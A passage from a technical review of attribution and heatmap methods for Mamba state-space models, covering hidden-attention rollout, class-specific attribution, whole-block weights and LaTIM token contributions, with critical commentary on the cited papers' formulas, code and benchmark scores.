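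Here λ is the layer index, and the identity matrix I represents the residual connection. The printed formula doesn't specify the order of multiplication. The order above, with later layers on the left, matches the released code and the flow of information.

With two layers and mean matrices M₁ and M₂, the product is I + M₁ + M₂ + M₂M₁. The last term covers influence that passes through both layers. If patch A gives patch B a weight of 0.3 in the first layer, and the classification token gives A a weight of 0.5 in the second, this path adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to B's entry in the classification token's row, even if the token gives B no weight directly. In a 24-layer model, the product expands to about 16.8 million terms, one for each subset of the layers.

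To make the heatmap, Ali and colleagues reshape the classification token's row of ρ into the patch grid and enlarge it to image size with bilinear interpolation. The heatmap's smooth contours come from the interpolation, since a 14 by 14 grid has only 196 numbers.

Rollout gives the residual connection a weight of 1 in every layer. That makes sense in a Transformer, where each row of attention weights also sums to 1, so the connection and the attention layer count equally. Rows of Mamba's hidden attention weights have no fixed sum, so if the mean weights in a layer sum to 0.01, the layer barely changes the map, even if its output projection multiplies the output a hundredfold. Negative weights are also a problem, because rollout counts a path through two of them as positive.

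The released code departs from the formula in ways that affect the picture. It combines only the last nine of 24 layers, and it divides each row of a layer's matrix by the row's sum. Because weights can be negative, that sum can be close to zero. For example, if a row's mean weights add up to −0.9, adding the identity matrix brings the sum to 0.1, and dividing by it multiplies every entry by ten.

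The code also seems to store just the classification token's row for each channel, because its function for unprocessed attention produces a map of the right size only in that case. When the rollout function adds this row to an identity matrix, it copies the row to every position, so every patch gets the classification token's weights. A true rollout also needs the other rows for every layer below the top one. Running each channel's recurrence backwards can multiply a row by its matrix without holding the full matrix in memory.

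Ali and colleagues direct users of the code to the repository of their follow-up work for the segmentation experiment, so the published scores may not come from these functions.

### A heatmap for one class

Rollout gives the same map for every class, so in a picture of a dog and a cat, it can't separate the evidence for "dog" from the evidence for "cat". To separate them, Ali and colleagues adapt Transformer-Attribution, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021. This method uses gradients, which measure how much the score for a chosen class would change if a number inside the network changed slightly.

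Transformer-Attribution multiplies the gradient of every attention weight in each head by a relevance score. These scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step. Transformer-Attribution then sets negative products to zero, averages over heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

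The Mamba version, Mamba-Attribution, replaces the relevance scores with hidden attention weights, which Ali and colleagues found gave better maps. It also takes the gradient of the block's output, $\hat y'$, so that the gate affects the result. The matrix for each layer is

$$\tilde\beta^{\lambda} = I + \left(\operatorname{mean}_d \nabla \hat y'^{\lambda,d} \circ \operatorname{mean}_d \alpha^{\lambda,d}\right)^{+},$$

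where the superscript + means that negative entries become zero. A negative mean gradient times a negative mean weight is positive, so it survives.

The result depends on whether averaging comes before or after multiplication. If the two channels with weights +1 and −1 have output gradients that are also +1 and −1, multiplying channel by channel gives 1 both times, with a mean of 1. Mamba-Attribution averages the weights and the gradients first, so it multiplies 0 by 0 and gets 0. Transformer-Attribution multiplies within each head before it averages, so it would keep this connection.

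The formula couldn't pair gradients with channels anyway. Ali and colleagues define $\hat y'$ after the output projection, so its d indexes residual-stream dimensions, while the d in the weights indexes channels. Gradients taken just before the output projection would match the channels one to one.

Averaging the gradients leaves one number per position, and the printed formula doesn't show how to multiply these numbers by a matrix. The code multiplies the weight on each patch by that patch's gradient. It also sets negative weights to zero before averaging and uses the largest positive gradient at each position instead of the mean. This avoids the cancellation in the example, but only by dropping the negative weight.

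### Scores on images

Ali and colleagues scored three kinds of map for Vision Mamba and for a vision Transformer of comparable size. The simplest, which they call raw attention, averages the weights over layers without multiplying the layers together. They state in their repository that all experiments used the small version of Vision Mamba, but the paper names the tiny version for the matrix figures.

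The segmentation test uses three measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map assigns correctly to object or background. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap of the predicted and true areas by the area the two cover together. The perturbation test masks 10% to 90% of the pixels and computes the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area is better when the most relevant pixels are masked first, and a larger area is better when the least relevant are masked first.

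| Map | Model | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU | Most relevant masked first | Least relevant masked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Vision Mamba | 67.64 | 74.88 | 45.09 | 17.27 | 34.03 |
| Raw attention | Transformer | 59.69 | 77.25 | 36.94 | 20.69 | 40.77 |
| Rollout | Vision Mamba | 71.01 | 80.78 | 51.51 | 18.81 | 41.87 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 66.84 | 80.34 | 47.85 | 20.60 | 43.53 |
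| Class-specific | Vision Mamba | 74.72 | 81.70 | 54.24 | 16.62 | 39.63 |
| Class-specific | Transformer | 79.26 | 84.85 | 60.63 | 15.35 | 48.09 |

Vision Mamba has a higher mIoU than the Transformer for rollout (51.51 against 47.85), but the Transformer leads by a wider margin for the class-specific map (60.63 against 54.24). Ali and colleagues write that Mamba is also ahead on all three segmentation measures for the class-specific map, but their table shows it behind on all three.

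Ali and colleagues warn that the scores can compare explanation methods on one model but can't establish that one architecture is more explainable than another. In the perturbation tests, for example, Vision Mamba mostly has the lower area under the curve whichever pixels are removed first. The researchers suggest that it may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and they propose a further experiment that blurs the patches instead.

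For Vision Mamba, the class-specific map scores best on all the segmentation measures and when the most relevant pixels are removed first. Rollout scores better when the least relevant pixels are removed first. An LRP-based version of the class-specific map reached an mIoU of 49.98, lower than plain rollout's.

Ali and colleagues ran ablations that changed one step at a time, and the scores varied with how the channels were combined. For rollout, the mean gave an mIoU of 51.51, the maximum 48.73 and the minimum 34.71. The minimum probably scored so low because the weights are signed, so it selects the most negative channel for every pair of positions. Multiplying the channels together gave an mIoU of 50.46, the highest pixel accuracy (74.04) and a much lower mAP (74.16), so the ranking of the methods depends on the measure. Discarding the smallest 80% of weights lowered the mIoU only to 48.95.

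Setting negative values to zero had a larger effect on the class-specific map. Its mIoU fell from 54.24 to 48.71 without this step, and to 48.16 when absolute values were used instead. Absolute values turn evidence against a class into evidence for it, though they do little harm in a drawing of one matrix.

### Scores on text

For language models, Ali and colleagues used two tests that resemble the image perturbations. The activation test starts with placeholders instead of words, restores the most relevant words first and tracks the probability of the correct answer. The pruning test replaces the least relevant words first and measures how far the model's output scores move from their original values.

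On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, class-specific maps for a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.915 on the activation test, where higher is better, and 1.765 on the pruning test, where lower is better. The Transformer method on a Pythia model of similar size scored 0.909 and 1.832. For models about twice as large, the activation scores were 0.918 for Mamba and 0.920 for Pythia. Ali and colleagues include the Transformers only for context. They also tried two smaller Mamba-2 models, whose activation scores were 0.872 and 0.885. The method therefore also works on models with heads, though these results are weak evidence that it works on large ones.

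How channels were combined and negative values handled also affected the results for text. For the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba, taking the maximum across channels lowered the activation score to 0.842, taking the minimum lowered it to 0.761, and keeping negative values lowered it to 0.756. The score in another row, labelled "mean aggregation", is 0.881. This is odd because the formula for the main method also uses a mean, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

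Ali and colleagues also used the maps to improve prompts. They fed explanations from a 790-million-parameter Mamba into AMPLIFY, a framework that adds them to the examples in a prompt. Accuracy rose from 44.54% to 53.11% on a sarcasm task, from 40.13% to 44.28% on formal fallacies and from 52.12% to 53.55% on common-sense questions. The comparison has no control with random explanations, so some of the gain may come from the extra prompt text rather than the maps.

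### A tool for exploring VMamba

In *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025), researchers at Visa describe an interactive tool for examining VMamba. They average over images to find patterns that don't depend on any single picture. VMamba has four stages of 2, 2, 8 and 2 blocks, and its grid shrinks from 56 by 56 patches in the first stage to 7 by 7 in the last. For each image, the tool takes one matrix per block, which already merges the four scan directions. The researchers don't explain how they combine the channels.

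The tool's first algorithm compares the blocks within a stage. It runs 1,000 test images through the model, collects every block's matrix and treats each matrix as one long list of numbers, almost 10 million of them in the first stage. It then reduces each list to a point on a flat plot, where similar matrices tend to be close together. Users can choose between three standard reduction methods: PCA, t-SNE and UMAP.

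In the resulting scatterplot, the points are coloured by block, and each block forms a separate cluster. The researchers conclude that blocks in the same stage have clearly different attention patterns. The plots support only the weaker claim that a block's matrices for different images resemble each other more than they resemble another block's. The researchers describe no normalisation, so two blocks with the same pattern but weights of different overall size could also form separate clusters.

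A second algorithm averages one block's matrices over the 1,000 images and turns each row of the average into a point, which represents what one patch draws from all the others. The point's colour shows the patch's column in the image, and its size shows the row. Patches from the same row or column often cluster together. When a user draws a loop around a cluster, a second view, the patch view, marks those patches in red on the image grid. Clicking a patch in this view colours all the others by the strength of its attention to them.

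With the patch view, the researchers found blocks that seem to complement each other. In one block of the third stage, a patch gives high weight to itself and to its own row and column, and in two others it gives these less weight than it gives the rest of the image.

The researchers suspected that the row and column clusters came from the order in which VMamba reads the patches. To test this, they retrained the model from scratch with three other orders: along the diagonals, in a spiral, and in Morton order, a zigzag that keeps nearby patches together. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the clusters followed the new order. With diagonal reading, for example, neighbours on a diagonal had similar patterns. In every version, one block gave high weight to whichever patches preceded the current one. This is much better evidence than the scatterplots alone, because the researchers changed the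 suspected cause and saw the clusters change.

They also claim that attention depends more on image content in later stages, since the clusters are less distinct there. The evidence is weak because averaging over 1,000 images removes most of what is specific to any one of them, and the last stage has only 49 patches, too few for clear clusters. The researchers acknowledge that the tool focuses on patterns that don't depend on content, and they plan to add views for single images.

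### Combining heads in a Granite hybrid

The *Granite 4.0 Mamba-2 Interpretability Tool*, a public web page, applies Ali and colleagues' formula to a hybrid language model from IBM's Granite family. It covers 28 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers, and sensibly uses a different colour scheme for each kind because their weights aren't on the same scale. IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny* lists 36 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers for three of the family's hybrids, so the tool probably runs a different one.

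Users can choose how the tool combines a layer's heads. This choice can change the picture a lot, because IBM's three hybrids have 48, 64 or 128 heads in each Mamba-2 layer. If one of 48 heads has a weight of 1 on a distant token and the rest have 0, the mean is about 0.02, which would barely be visible, while the maximum is 1. But a map of maxima can take each entry from a different head, so it may not match any single head.

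Cancellation is less of a problem here than in Mamba-1, because heads that share B and C also share their pattern of signs. The mean over these heads can still be misleading, because heads with large step sizes tend to have large weights and dominate the mean.

### Maps that don't show hidden attention

Some heatmaps in papers on Mamba models come from layers other than the Mamba layers. In *MambaVision*, Hatamizadeh and Kautz (2024) present a hybrid vision model and show maps from its self-attention layers. The maps neatly cover an aircraft, the head and tail of a bird, and a person with the object they are holding. In each of the model's last two stages, the first half of the layers use a modified Mamba mixer and the second half use self-attention, and Hatamizadeh and Kautz offer the maps as support for this arrangement. The maps don't show the Mamba layers' weights, although the vectors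 that reach the attention layers already contain information that the Mamba layers moved between patches.

The "activation maps" in *RNN as Linear Transformer* come from a pure Mamba model, but they measure how similar the classification token's vector is to each patch's vector. Compared with outlines of the objects, the self-attention maps were the most accurate, followed by Mamba's, which had noisier backgrounds, and then linear attention's. The maps don't directly show the attention weights, because the classification token's vector can end up similar to that of a patch that received little weight.

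## Weights for the whole block and token contributions

A hidden attention weight covers only the recurrence, so a heatmap can attribute to one token information that the convolution brought in from the token before it, or show full weight for a channel whose gate is nearly closed. Zimerman and colleagues address this with a whole-block weight that covers the convolution, activation, recurrence and gate.

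### Four matrices

They write each step as a matrix that acts on one channel's values across the whole sequence. Let u be those values immediately after the input projection.

The convolution is a matrix F. Each of its rows holds the same few learned weights, shifted one place along from the row above. The activation is not linear, but SiLU(c) equals c times the sigmoid of c. If the sigmoids keep the values they had in a particular run, the activation becomes a diagonal matrix S, which rescales each position separately. The recurrence is the matrix α of hidden attention weights. The gate is another diagonal matrix, G, which multiplies the output at each position by one number. Together they give

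$$y = G\,\alpha\,S\,F\,u = H\,u.$$

Each entry of H is a whole-block weight. If the convolution covers w positions and gives weight $f_r$ to the value r positions back, the entry is

$$H_{i,j} = g_i \sum_{r=0}^{w-1} \alpha_{i,j+r}\; s_{j+r}\; f_r,$$

where g is the gate, s is the sigmoid factor, and α is 0 for positions after i. With the usual width of four, token j enters the memory at its own position and at the next three, and the whole-block weight adds up these routes.

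In the third row of the toy channel, the recurrence weights are 0.030, 1.820 and 0.5. In this example, the values before the convolution are 2, −1 and 1, the convolution adds half of the previous value to the current one, and the gate at position 3 is 0.5.

| Token | Value before the convolution | Recurrence weight | Whole-block weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.241 | 0.481 |
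| 2 | −1 | 1.820 | 0.533 | −0.533 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.156 |

Token 1's weight is eight times as large as before, even though the gate halves everything. Most of that weight comes through position 2, where the channel writes strongly. The contributions sum to 0.104, the channel's output. But in the convolution, half of token 1's value exactly cancels token 2's, so the channel stores nothing at position 2. The two largest contributions in the table come mostly from these canceling terms, and a heatmap of absolute values would make both tokens look important.

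Zimerman and colleagues leave out the input and output projections because these mix channels, not tokens. They compare the projections to the feed-forward layers of a Transformer, which also process one position at a time. Their method still gives one matrix per channel, so the problems of averaging over channels remain. They also leave out biases and the skip term. A bias in the convolution would be hard to include because its share of the output doesn't belong to any token.

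If we fix the measure of the channels' size at its value from when the model ran, Mamba-2's normalisation is one more diagonal matrix to the left of G. Zimerman and colleagues call the operation root-mean-square normalisation, but their printed formula subtracts the mean before measuring the size, which root-mean-square normalisation doesn't do. The model's code is therefore the better guide for computing these weights.

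Zimerman and colleagues compare the normalisation to the softmax because both rescale rows. The comparison is loose, since the rows still don't sum to 1. Within one channel, neither the gate nor the normalisation changes the relative sizes of the weights in a row, though a negative gate value reverses all their signs. They mainly affect the result of combining channels, because a channel with a nearly closed gate contributes little to it.

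The same derivation works for RWKV and Griffin, two other recurrent architectures, which also combine a short filter, a linear recurrence and a gate.

### Results on the same models

Zimerman and colleagues repeated the segmentation and perturbation tests on the small Vision Mamba. Switching from the recurrence weight to the whole-block weight raised mIoU for the class-specific map from 54.24 to 62.51. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve fell from 16.62 to 11.35 (lower is better). Each cell in the table gives the score with the recurrence weight, then with the whole-block weight.

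| Map | mIoU | Most relevant masked first | Least relevant masked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.09 → 47.28 | 17.3 → 13.3 | 34.0 → 47.7 |
| Rollout | 51.51 → 58.48 | 18.8 → 12.8 | 41.9 → 50.0 |
| Class-specific | 54.24 → 62.51 | 16.6 → 11.4 | 39.6 → 51.3 |

Both halves of each cell use the same model, so Vision Mamba's possible sensitivity to masked patches can't explain these gains. Greater sensitivity would also lower both perturbation scores, but using the whole-block weight moves them in opposite directions. For the class-specific map, the gap between the scores grows from 23 to 40 points. This wider gap is stronger evidence than the rise in mIoU, which only shows that the maps agree better with human outlines.

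The gains on text are smaller. On ARC-Easy, the activation score rose from 0.915 to 0.934 for the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba model and from 0.918 to 0.939 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The pruning error fell from 1.765 to 1.588 and from 1.239 to 1.082, respectively. The caption of the published table reverses whether higher or lower is better for both measures, but the arrows in the table's header are correct. Zimerman and colleagues also fine-tuned a Mamba model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the new weights again did better on both tests.

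They also used the image maps for weakly supervised segmentation, where a classifier trained only on image labels must produce rough outlines of objects. On the Pascal VOC 2012 images, the outlines from Vision Mamba reached an mIoU of 52.11. Class activation maps, an older kind of heatmap, reached 35.99 on a Transformer of similar size, and Toco, a method designed for this task, reached 61.10. The scores varied widely between classes. Vision Mamba's maps scored 77.33 for aeroplanes and 20.76 for dogs, while the class activation maps scored 17.53 and 55.27. The model and the heatmap method both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

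### Which parts matter

An ablation on the segmentation test measured what each part of the formula for the weights adds to the class-specific map. It removed parts from the formula and left the model unchanged.

| Parts in the weight | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 79.60 | 86.40 | 62.51 |
| Without the activation | 79.32 | 86.22 | 62.41 |
| Without the gate | 75.11 | 80.12 | 55.78 |
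| Recurrence only | 72.39 | 80.09 | 53.19 |
| Without the convolution | 70.01 | 78.87 | 50.64 |
| Without the recurrence | 42.99 | 64.13 | 26.01 |

Adding the gate and activation to the recurrence alone lowers mIoU by 2.6 points, so a more complete formula is not always better. Adding the convolution and activation instead raises it by 2.6 points, and adding the convolution, activation and gate together raises it by 9.3. The gate's effect depends on whether the convolution is also included, so the table can't be used to assign each part a fixed share of the improvement.

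Zimerman and colleagues don't explain this interaction, but they observe that the convolution smooths the matrices. Smoothing could raise a segmentation score by itself, because objects are connected regions and a smoother map has fewer holes. To check this, one could blur the recurrence-only map with a fixed filter and score it again, or run the ablation on the perturbation test. The paper reports neither for Vision Mamba, so the ablation is weak evidence about which parts make the map more faithful.

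The low score without the recurrence is unsurprising because the convolution reaches only a few patches per layer, which leaves the classification token's row with little information beyond its immediate neighbours. The recurrence-only score is about a point below the original method's 54.24, although both use the recurrence alone, so differences of about that size between rows may come from implementation details.

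### One vector for each pair of tokens

A layer in the 370-million-parameter Mamba has 2,048 channels, and the whole-block weight still gives a separate number for each. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) replaces these numbers with a single vector for each pair of tokens. The vector is what token j adds to the block's output at position i, after the gate and the output projection.

Unlike a weight, a contribution vector accounts for the token's value and the output projection. It therefore shows, as no average of the weights can, whether a token's effects on different channels add up or cancel in the residual stream.

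With every symbol inside the brackets now standing for one number per channel, and ∘ for multiplication channel by channel, the contribution is

$$T_{i\leftarrow j} = W_o^{\top}\left[\,g_i \circ \sum_{r=0}^{w-1}\left(\alpha_{i,j+r}+\delta_{i,j+r}D\right)\circ \mathrm{SiLU}(f_r\circ u_j)\right].$$

Here $W_o$ is the output projection and D holds the skip constants. The symbol δ is 1 when position j + r is the reading position and 0 otherwise. The paper's printed indices start one place late, so a token would never contribute through its own position. The formula above corrects this. For Mamba-2, Pitorro and Treviso multiply by the fixed normalisation factor before the output projection, much as Zimerman and colleagues do.

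The contributions at position i should sum to the block's output there, but the activation, SiLU, is not additive. SiLU(a + b) generally differs from SiLU(a) + SiLU(b). The convolution adds pieces from several tokens before the activation, so there is no unique way to divide the result among them. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each piece separately and accept the resulting error. They also tried replacing SiLU with first- and second-order Taylor expansions, which are polynomials that match it near zero, but SiLU itself gave the smallest error overall.

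In the toy channel, the pieces at position 2 are 1 and −1, so the true activation is SiLU(0) = 0. Applying SiLU to each piece separately gives 0.731 and −0.269, which sum to 0.462. Multiplying this sum by the recurrence weight of 1.820 adds an error of 0.84 to the channel output before the gate, where the true value is 0.21. The error in a trained model depends on how often pieces cancel in this way.

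Holding the sigmoid fixed, as in the whole-block weight, would avoid the error. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the pieces would become 0.5 and −0.5 and sum to 0. Apart from the convolution's bias, the contributions would then sum exactly to the output of an unmodified model. Pitorro and Treviso already treat Mamba-2's normalisation this way, but they don't report trying it for the activation. An exact sum wouldn't prove that the division among tokens is right, because many divisions have the same sum.

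### Turning a vector into a score

To draw a heatmap, one needs a single number for each pair. Pitorro and Treviso use three scoring rules from research on Transformers.

The norm is the length of a token's contribution vector. The norm used here is mostly the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It doesn't depend on direction, so two tokens whose vectors cancel each other can both score highly.

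ALTI measures how much smaller the block's output $y_i$ would be without the token's vector. Size here means the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values:

$$C_{i,j} \propto \big[\,\|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{i\leftarrow j}\|_1\,\big]_+ .$$

The + sign sets negative results to zero, so tokens whose contributions oppose the final output score zero. Dividing by the row's total then makes each row sum to 1.

ALTI-Logit measures how much the contribution vector raises the score of a particular output word. It takes the dot product of the contribution with that word's vector in the final projection, traces the result back through the earlier layers to the input tokens, and sums the results across layers. The scores can be negative.

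The rules can give completely different results. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), so the output is (1, 1), and the output word's vector is (1, 0). Suppose also that this is the first layer, so no tracing back is needed.

| Contribution vector | ℓ2 norm | ALTI | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

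If the two longest of three token vectors largely cancel, removing either would make the output larger, so ALTI gives all of the contribution to the token with the shortest vector. A heatmap of contributions is therefore hard to interpret unless it is labelled with the scoring rule.

### Copying random strings

Pitorro and Treviso first tested the maps on a task with a known answer. They trained models with 13 million parameters to read 50 random tokens and a separator, then repeat the tokens. A good map should show a diagonal line linking each copied token to its source. They used the layer where each model seemed to do the copying, the fourth in Mamba-1 and the third in Mamba-2.

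They compared LaTIM with MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for Mamba-1, and with the two kinds of map from Ali and colleagues: hidden attention and the class-specific attribution built on it. The AUC in the table is the probability that a correct pair scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision gives more importance to the top of the ranking. Recall at K is the share of all correct pairs that are among the K highest scores.

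| Method | Mamba-1 AUC | Mamba-1 average precision | Mamba-1 recall at K | Mamba-2 AUC | Mamba-2 average precision | Mamba-2 recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Class-specific attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| LaTIM, ℓ2 norm | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
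| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

For Mamba-2, LaTIM with the ℓ2 norm has an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for hidden attention, and the gains on the other two measures are also large. For Mamba-1, the AUC rises only from 0.84 to 0.88, and the best recall is 0.36. A poor map can still have a high AUC here because only 148 of the 2,500 pairs of source and copied tokens are correct, those on three diagonals.

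Pitorro and Treviso count three diagonals as correct because they accept the neighbours of the true source as well as the source itself. They chose this standard because their heatmaps showed a band around the diagonal. The standard makes sense for a block with a convolution, but they based it partly on the maps they were testing. Still, a model that repeats random tokens has to get each one from its source, so the expected pattern has a firmer basis here than in ordinary text.

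The comparison also doesn't include the whole-block weight. Unlike hidden attention, LaTIM covers the convolution and gate, includes the values, and applies the output projection. The copying scores can't show which of these differences produced the improvement.

### Aligning translations

Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million and 370 million parameters to translate transcribed talks, then checked whether each English word's row in the map matched it to the right German or French word. The alignment error rate compares the map's links with reference links, and ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for none. People made the reference links by hand for one set of German sentences, and an automatic alignment tool produced the rest.

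On the hand-aligned sentences, LaTIM with the ℓ2 norm had an error rate of 0.44 for the larger Mamba-1 and 0.52 for the larger Mamba-2, compared with 0.85 for hidden attention on both models. LaTIM's best results were on French, with error rates of 0.35 and 0.37 for the two sizes of Mamba-2, compared with 0.69 and 0.78 for hidden attention.

These figures are for whichever layer did best. Methods that combine all the layers don't have that advantage. One of them, MambaLRP, still came close to LaTIM's best layer on the hand-aligned sentences, with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two sizes of Mamba-1, compared with 0.46 and 0.44 for LaTIM. It also beat LaTIM's own whole-network score, ALTI-Logit, which had 0.68 and 0.69. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that single layers may be better than whole-network maps for finding alignments, but a user without reference links wouldn't know which layer to choose.

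The convolution may be part of the reason hidden attention scores so poorly. If it moves information one place along, a map of the recurrence can consistently point to the word after the right one, and the error rate counts every such link as wrong. Shifting the hidden attention map by a place or two before scoring it would test this, but the paper doesn't report doing so. Word alignment is also a test of plausibility, so a map would lose points for correctly showing that the model used the rest of a sentence to choose a word.

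Pitorro and Treviso used the same task to measure the error from the SiLU approximation. For the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, the average difference between the layer's output and the sum of the contributions was 0.21 in the first third of the network, 0.45 in the middle third and 0.57 in the last. They don't compare these differences with the size of the outputs, so it is hard to judge how large the errors are.

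To make the decomposition exact, they then continued the model's pretraining for 33,000 steps, about a billion tokens, while gradually removing the SiLU before the recurrence. After fine-tuning, this model had an alignment error rate of 0.46 and a translation quality of 83.3 on COMET, a standard automatic score. The SiLU model with the same extra training had 0.46 and 83.6, so removing the activation lowered translation quality only slightly, but the exact contributions didn't produce better alignments. Replacing SiLU with ReLU gave worse results on every measure, and the decomposition error reached 1.07 in the last layers.

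This result suggests that the approximation does little harm to alignment scores in a model of this size. The exact maps describe a retrained model, so the maps of existing models are still approximate.

### Finding numbers and counting words

Pitorro and Treviso also applied LaTIM to pretrained Mamba-2 models on two tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long texts. In passkey retrieval, the text assigns numbers to made-up keys, and the model has to return the number for one of them. With a single key in 1,024 tokens, models of all four sizes answered correctly at least 99% of the time. Accuracy was between 58% and 68% with two keys, and between 28% and 60% with four.

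In one example, the text gives 4612365 for "determined-consignment" and 5661907 for "itchy-obligation". When prompted for the second number, the 370-million-parameter model output the first. LaTIM's map highlights both numbers. The hidden attention map highlights words such as "determined" and "mentioned", which don't help explain the error.

The map led to a more general check of the answers. With two keys, this model answered 65.4% of questions about the first correctly and 47.3% of those about the second. With four keys, it scored 53.6% for the first and 26.7% for the rest. Relative to the first key, accuracy fell by 28% with two keys and 50% with four. Pitorro and Treviso report these declines as 38% and 101%, but those figures measure how much higher accuracy was for the first key.

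The bias towards the first key is clear from the answers alone. The map adds a possible explanation, that the first number contributes more than it should, but one published example is weak evidence for this. Removing that contribution and checking whether the answer changes would be a much better test.

In the other task, the models had to find the three most frequent made-up words in a passage, and they did badly. In one passage, a word occurred 68 times, and its first few occurrences had much higher scores than the rest. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that this may be why the models miscount. Decay alone would produce the opposite pattern, with higher scores for more recent tokens. The scores would fit a layer that writes a word strongly when it is new and weakly when it repeats, but they don't establish that mechanism.

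Pitorro and Treviso acknowledge that retrieval is harder to evaluate than copying or translation, and they suggest asking people to judge the maps. They also warn that readers may mistake a partial map for a full account of the model's reasoning. Hybrid models may need a modified decomposition.

### One map per layer, without the channels

The 370-million-parameter Mamba has 48 layers and 98,304 hidden attention matrices for one text. LaTIM reduces these to 48 maps. Researchers don't have to choose between means, maxima and absolute values across channels, because the output projection combines the channels with the model's own weights and signs. Every contribution is a vector in the residual stream, so all the layers share a common unit. Comparing norms across layers can still mislead, because a vector of a given length matters less where the residual vector is longer. ALTI avoids this problem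 by making each row sum to 1, but its maps then don't show whether a layer's whole output is large or negligible.

A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and storing a vector of 1,024 numbers for each pair would take 2 gigabytes per layer. Computing one row at a time and keeping only the scores avoids most of this storage.

Because a layer's map sums over channels, it can't be used to find out how long a particular channel remembers or what it stores. If one channel carries a name for 500 tokens and another cancels its output at the current position, the map shows nothing, although the name is still in memory and may matter at the next position. A strong score could come from one channel or from a thousand. In principle, a reader can recover the channels by stopping just before the sum, because the output projection is linear and each contribution vector is a sum of one vector per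 channel, but that again leaves 2,048 maps per layer.

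## What the weights leave out when the input also sets the dynamics

The hidden attention weight, the whole-block weight and LaTIM's contribution vectors all use the Δ, B and C that the layer computed for one input. The resulting matrix reproduces the output exactly for that input, but changing a token changes the matrix. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) describes the layer, in control engineering terms, as linear only "along each realized trajectory".

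A token therefore affects later outputs in two ways. The channel stores the token's value, and the token also changes how much earlier memory the layer keeps, what it writes and what it reads. A row of weights shows how much of each stored value reaches the output, but not which token made the other stored values fade.

### Weight, contribution and removal effect

In the last row of the toy channel, token 2 has the largest weight but adds nothing to the output, because its value is 0. If its step size is 0 instead of 3, the channel neither forgets nor writes anything at that position. Token 1's weight then rises from 0.030 to 0.607, and the last output rises from 0.530 to 1.107, because token 2 no longer erases most of token 1.

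The removal effect in the table is the output with the token minus the output without it. Position 3 still reads the memory when token 3's step size is 0.

| Token | Weight | Contribution | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 1.820 | 0 | −0.576 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.480 |

Token 3's removal effect is slightly smaller than its contribution because token 3 also erases a little of token 1. The contributions sum to the output, 0.530, but the removal effects sum to −0.066 because removing one token changes what the others contribute.

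The contribution column gives the part of this output that came from each token's stored value, and the removal effect column gives how the output changes when the model runs without that token. The weight of 1.820 is how much the output would rise if token 2's value in this channel were 1 instead of 0 and everything else stayed the same.

A token can have a value of 0 in one channel but a large step size there, because the layer computes the step size from all the channels. The others may raise the channel's score to 2.95, which softplus turns into a step size of 3. A full stop, for example, might carry no information about the subject of a sentence and still clear a channel that stores the subject.

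In a trained model, the effect of removing a token depends on how one removes it. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, define the effect for an image region as the class score for the original image minus the score after a baseline value replaces the region. This takes another model run for each region. In a Mamba model, the replacement patch has its own step size and may also erase memory. If a blank token with value 0 and step size 1 replaced token 2 in the toy channel, the output would be 0.723 and the effect −0.193, a third of the effect of skipping the position. Deleting a word from a text makes the convolution mix words that weren't neighbours before.

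### The full derivative

Calculus separates the two routes. Let $x_{j,e}$ be the value that enters the recurrence at position j in channel e, and let $y_{i,d}$ be the output of channel d at position i. With one state coordinate, and without the skip term, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial y_{i,d}}{\partial x_{j,e}} = \underbrace{\delta_{d,e}\,\alpha_{i,j}}_{\text{direct: in the map}} + \underbrace{C_i P_{i,j}\left(A\,a_j h_{j-1} + B_j x_{j,d}\right)\frac{\partial \Delta_{j,d}}{\partial x_{j,e}}}_{\text{through } \Delta\text{: not in the map}} + \underbrace{C_i P_{i,j}\,\Delta_{j,d}\,x_{j,d}\,\frac{\partial B_j}{\partial x_{j,e}}}_{\text{through } B\text{: not in the map}} + \underbrace{\delta_{i,j}\,h_i\,\frac{\partial C_i}{\partial x_{j,e}}}_{\text{through } C\text{: not in the map}}$$

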